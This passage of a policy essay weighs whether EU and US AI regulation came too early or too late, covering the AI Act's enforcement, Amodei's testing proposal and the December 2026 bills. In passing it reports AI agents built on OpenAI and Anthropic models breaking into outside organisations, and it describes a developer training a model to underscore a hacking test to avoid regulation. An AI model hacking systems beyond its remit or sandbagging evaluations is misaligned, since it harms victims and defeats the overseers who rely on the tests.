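The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but it brings back the risk that the duties will begin before the standards are ready. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. If they are not ready by December 2027, the EU will again have to choose between enforcing the rules without them and postponing.

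The Omnibus softened the duty to train staff in AI and moved machinery largely under separate product law. But it also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose models, authority over many systems that companies build on their own models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the proposal was still under negotiation that postponing the high-risk duties did not directly affect the office's powers over the models themselves.

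### Enforcement since August 2026

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now investigate providers of general-purpose models, order them to make changes and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A few days earlier, it had emerged that an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

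According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, covering security, independent testing and monitoring after release. In September Regnier, who had ruled out a pause the year before, told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

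By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also summarises an open letter urging the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories worry that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

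It is unclear how far the powers extend. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on when a company places something on the market. Some of the models that broke into real systems were still in testing. The Commission maintains that a provider's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The duty to assess and reduce risks would therefore apply during testing, but a recall is of little use before a model is released.

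The AI Office is also small for its task. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

### Faults of timing and faults of design

Critics can reasonably cite this history to support the too-early argument. Legislators were regulating a technology that kept changing, which is also the policy analyst Anton Leicht's general complaint about AI regulation. They had to add a chapter midway through negotiations, and within months of the Act's entry into force, its threshold had become a poorer guide to what a model could do. If they had started in 2023, they would probably have written a more coherent law on general-purpose models.

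The postponed duties are much weaker evidence for that argument. Banks were scoring borrowers by computer long before 2021, and ChatGPT did not make the harm of unfairly refusing someone a loan any harder to understand. The duties were postponed mainly because the standards were late. The first took 41 months from the Commission's request to publication. If the law had started later, the standards would probably have come later too. Immature science may explain some of the delay, since it is hard to standardise the robustness of an AI system when researchers disagree about how to measure it, and to that extent waiting would have helped. But legislators also set the date for the duties before anyone knew when companies would have the means to comply, which was a flaw in the law's design.

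The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act has a different design fault, which is that it requires too much of high-risk systems. She says the Omnibus gave Brussels more time but made changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the same excessive burden will arrive in December 2027, and passing the same requirements ten years later would not have made them any lighter.

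The case for having started early rests on the Act's powers over general-purpose AI. The AI Office used them within about three weeks of receiving them, during a run of incidents. The duty to report has also produced some information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. The Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another incident, in May. Without the Act, OpenAI would not have been required to report it.

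If the EU had waited for the incidents to begin before creating these powers, it would probably have needed years to put them in place. The Parliament adopted its position on foundation models in June 2023, and the Commission could enforce the resulting rules 37 months later. At that pace, a law begun in July 2026 would be enforceable in August 2029. The EU can move faster, since the Omnibus took only eight months from proposal to entry into force, but postponing a duty takes far less preparation than building a regulator.

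The deepfake ban is a fairer comparison. Legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, Musk's chatbot, around the start of 2026, and it took effect that December. They did this in under a year partly because they had an AI Act to amend and a bill already under way. A simple ban might have been possible without the Act, but an office with technical staff, investigative powers and an agreed code for testing frontier models would have taken much longer to set up.

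China has corrected its early rules faster. Its internet regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated text, images, sound and video, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. The rules concentrated on deepfakes and labelling, and contained little on how companies should train a chatbot for the general public. In April 2023 the regulator published draft measures on generative AI. It softened them after public comment, and they took effect on 15 August, seven months after the deep synthesis rules had. Going from draft to binding rule took about four months, compared with 51 months for the EU's duties on general-purpose AI. The comparison is not entirely fair to the EU, because China's officials needed neither a vote in a legislature nor the agreement of 27 governments, and one of their main aims was to control what the public reads. But it suggests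 that a badly aimed rule does less damage where officials can quickly add another.

It is not yet clear that Europe's early start makes frontier models safer. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applied from August 2025 and did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, but the Commission had no power to punish violations in that first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". By the end of November, nearly four months into enforcement, campaigners were still urging the Commission to move beyond requests for information.

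## The United States in 2025 and 2026: had the moment come?

In the summer of 2025 the United States had no federal statute on frontier models, and the Senate was considering a large budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules restrict what such a bill may contain, so the Commerce Committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

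The moratorium was the most rigid form of the argument for waiting, because it would have made the states wait ten years regardless of what anyone learned in the meantime.

### Leicht's case against both a ban and a comprehensive law

The next day, in his essay *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht wrote that he was glad the moratorium had failed, because governments might need to act on AI urgently at any point. But he thought its opponents had skipped the fair question of when it is too early to regulate a technology that moves this fast. He admitted that if the US government had asked him for an ideal AI policy, he could not have given a very strong answer.

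Leicht's difficulty was that the important details of an AI law depend on how companies build AI, which keeps changing. In mid-2025 companies were moving towards agents that use a great deal of computing power while they work. A law for such agents might define a capable system by that computing power, whereas a law for the previous generation would use the computing power spent on training. Such changes had already caught the EU unprepared twice. Leicht also did not know whether the law should apply to models, whole systems or companies.

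Leicht doubted that lawmakers could see the next change coming. Little can be learned from chip purchases, because the same chips serve almost any kind of AI, and nobody could have predicted reasoning models from them. Effects on jobs, growth and safety are easier to interpret, but they appear late, and a small gain in ability might suddenly make a system far more consequential. He therefore accepted much of the reply that waiting would leave regulation too late.

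Transparency laws avoid part of this problem, since a duty to report tests and incidents makes sense however a model works. Such reports also help officials learn what companies are building. State legislators were already moving in this direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main bills in California, New York and Michigan emphasized disclosure more and liability less than SB 1047 had. Leicht supported such laws but thought they were far too small for the problem. He also thought they were bad politics, because an advocate who calls AI the riskiest technology ever and then asks for minimal rules gives politicians little to champion. That worry looks overstated, since California, New York and Illinois had all passed transparency laws by early 2026.

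The other possibility was a conditional rule. Leicht thought the idea was elegant in theory but would do very badly in practice, first because nobody can measure the condition well enough. Companies cannot tell when an expert panel will decide that the rule applies to them, and they can manipulate a test score. If a rule takes effect when a model scores 80 per cent on a test of hacking skill, a developer whose model could score 90 might train it to score only 75, and the rule would not apply to it. The second problem is political. Voters want to see a concern dealt with, and a lawmaker earns little credit for a statute that does nothing for years.

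The measurement problem is most serious for conditions based on test scores. A company would find it harder to disguise its revenue, which SB 53 uses, or a break-in that outsiders have noticed. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, and a rule that takes effect only after a break-in cannot prevent the first one.

Leicht concluded that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He wanted either a reliable way to recognise a lasting technical approach or a conditional rule that politicians would have a reason to pass.

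### Amodei's claim that the evidence had arrived

The federal campaign against state AI laws soon resumed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against them, and Governor Gavin Newsom's office denounced it the same day in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), the order let the attorney general sue states whose AI laws went beyond a "minimally burdensome" national policy and threatened those states' federal funding.

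Four months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities that no earlier model had shown. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described a remarkable shift among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, wrote that an "ad hoc licensing regime" was replacing companies' freedom to train, test and release models as they liked.

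In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for binding rules had come. He named the Collingridge dilemma and proposed dealing with it in stages. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself behave dangerously, but not what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, expecting to use what they revealed to design narrower rules later. After Mythos Preview, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here".

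Amodei drew partly on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He reported that the policy's fixed requirements had repeatedly turned out to miss the point. He said a list of such requirements was likely to put 95 per cent of the compliance effort into items of little importance while omitting some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. He said the same worry had given him mixed feelings about SB 1047, which showed in two public letters from Anthropic. In the first, in July 2024, the company offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, chiefly so that the state would punish harm instead of prescribing precautions. In the second, in August, it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

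He now wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. This partly answers Leicht's objection, because a test for hacking ability applies however the developer produced that ability. But the proposal still uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to decide which models to test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wants officials to review the criteria every year and eventually measure capability instead, which would bring back Leicht's measurement problem.

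### Whether the dates fit

The essay's evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He was therefore asking Congress to act on those two dangers before the evidence was complete. That is sensible if the harm could be enormous, but it isn't the rule he says Anthropic followed in 2024. His case on autonomy grew stronger that summer, when AI agents broke into outside organisations.

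Amodei's own figures also make it doubtful that Congress could pass a law in time. He says that Congress can take several years to act, that the first government measures are at least a year behind the technology, and that powerful AI, the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is likely if present trends last another year or two. If Congress took three years from June 2026, its law would pass in mid-2029, one to two years after powerful AI arrived on his timeline. That arrival need not be the point when control becomes too difficult, but he expects powerful AI to transform military and economic power.

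Amodei hoped that public concern would make Congress move much faster than usual. Even so, his essay repeats the too-early argument for the next stage of regulation. He wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need harsher rules, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". If Congress needs several years and those systems are a year or two away, it would have to start on the harsher rules now, or at least pass a conditional rule.

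The case of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much warning a new danger allows. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, and it released the first public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, about two months after the unveiling. In those two months officials could question the company and tell others to repair their systems, but no legislature could have written and enforced a testing law. The delay also depended on Anthropic's choice, and another developer might have released such a model at once or given no notice of it. State transparency laws had little chance to help, since California's took effect only that January, and Amodei does not credit them in his essay with any of the evidence that changed his mind.

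### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic sells the kind of model it wants the government to test, and The Decoder reported that it had filed draft papers for a stock-market listing in early June. Compulsory testing could burden its rivals, and warnings about a model's power also advertise the model. The first concern is reduced because the proposed rules would cover only developers that pass the training threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would exempt almost every start-up.

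The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October is harder to reconcile with the essay. Hashim (2026) analysed a leaked copy in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or to the independent evaluators'. Evaluators could certify themselves. The department could never set standards for them or say what counts as a safe model, yet the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. In June Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

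Amodei had also asked in June for protection against political favouritism, which a court offers. But only another act of Congress could have strengthened the draft's rules, and Amodei had just explained how slow Congress is. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Officials with no stake in Anthropic had reached conclusions similar to Amodei's about the risks, so the episode doesn't show that he was wrong about them. But it suggests that a company may think the time is right for regulation in general but not for a strong regulator.

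### Those who still wanted to wait

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a July statement by economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. John Cochrane argued for waiting in a reply that year on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He complained that the signatories wanted to steer AI while admitting they did not understand what it would do. He said economists should first document a market failure, then show that a regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulators themselves might fail. He saw no sign of mass unemployment, with the jobless rate at 4.1 per cent, and thought governments could respond to job losses if they came.

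Cochrane was also wary of requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model. A chatbot is a means of communication, so he expected the regulator to begin by checking the chatbot's answers about the 2020 election, or, in China, about Tiananmen Square. He thought the largest companies would welcome this requirement because they had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and feared competition.

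Cochrane's argument is persuasive about jobs, because unemployment appears in monthly statistics and a government can extend benefits or change tax rules afterwards. It is weaker about hacking. When one company's AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim suffers losses that the developer does not bear, which is a textbook market failure. Cochrane rightly observed that no regulator had told Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane. Congress first regulated air safety in 1926, 23 years after the Wrights' first flight. But an early crash killed at most a few people and designers could learn from each one, whereas a dangerous ability in a widely used model reaches all its users at once. Limiting the government's power to a few named dangers, as Amodei proposed, would partly address the fear of censorship, provided the courts enforced the limits.

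*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, goes further than Cochrane and argues that neither the states nor Washington can regulate AI effectively. If that is right, more evidence would not help, so this is an argument for never regulating AI rather than for waiting.

Dean Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he feared overcorrection, in which society would lock itself into a poor arrangement and so bring about the future it was trying to avoid. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) discusses a later post in which Ball weighed the cyber and biological dangers of very capable models against the strong case for avoiding broad advance regulation. Stout judges a rule by whether it acts where the risk arises. A testing law confined to frontier models meets that standard better than a general AI code. Ball has since announced, in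 The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he has joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, so he too now has an employer with a stake in the outcome.

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) makes a more practical proposal. He worries that rules based on conjecture prevent the experiments that would test it, and so preserve the uncertainty used to justify them. He would set up an observatory with technical staff, access to company data and reports of near misses, and a direct line to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a use. This is the best version of the advice to wait, because he specifies who will be watching and what will happen next. But, like other ways of gathering evidence, the observatory would need an early law to make companies cooperate.

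### Building the capacity first

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, recommends much the same measures for a different reason. The previous proposal is based on distrust of speculation about future harm, whereas Winter and Bullock start from a real possibility that AI will transform society within about ten years. They think AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, and that some regulation will eventually be necessary. They argue that if governments wait until the facts are unmistakable before they start building capacity, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

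They therefore want governments to prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. Their list includes reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, secure exchange of information between allies, and definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They say this would cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for hiring government scientists, but less so for compulsory testing before release, which is also on their list and could delay a product. They also argue that when the stakes are this high, almost any measure that slightly improves the odds is worthwhile, but this principle could justify many useless programmes. Cochrane would add that a government may misuse the powers it builds up.

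Experience with later proposals supports their main point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, which relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. The paper found that important requirements depended on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. A requirement to test models before release would work only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

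### The bills of December 2026

Congress was drafting at unusual speed by then. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reported that they introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July. A Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups then urged senators to keep state laws and add binding federal standards, arguing that the summer's incidents had shown that disclosure alone was not enough.

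*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main bills on 4 December, 17 months after the moratorium vote. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards and allow limits on how fast the models' capabilities grow.

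None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The table compares that delay with Amodei's forecast, counting his "year or two" from June 2026.

| SAFE AI Act becomes law | Most measures begin | If powerful AI arrives in June 2027 | If it arrives in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | June 2028 | 12 months late | Same month |
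| June 2027 | December 2028 | 18 months late | 6 months late |
| December 2027 | June 2029 | 24 months late | 12 months late |

The scenario in the first row is nearly impossible, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The SAFE AI Act also has only one Republican sponsor, and President Trump could veto it. If powerful AI arrived in 2032 instead, all three scenarios would leave years to spare, so anyone who doubts Amodei's forecast has much less reason to object to the delay.

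Almost as soon as it passes, the draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model. This resembles a conditional rule triggered by an official's judgement, and it would greatly shorten the lead time for an obvious danger. For a less obvious danger, the Secretary would need good tests to know which model to stop, and most of the testing system would not exist for another year and a half.

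The White House can move faster than Congress, but a president can drop his demands just as quickly. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing is in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

Cutting the Commerce Department's 18 months of preparation to six by statute might only repeat the EU's mistake of setting a date before the standards were ready. Starting the work before the bill passes would be safer. If Congress takes 12 months to pass the Act and the department does 12 of its 18 months of preparation in that time, most duties could start after 18 months instead of 30.
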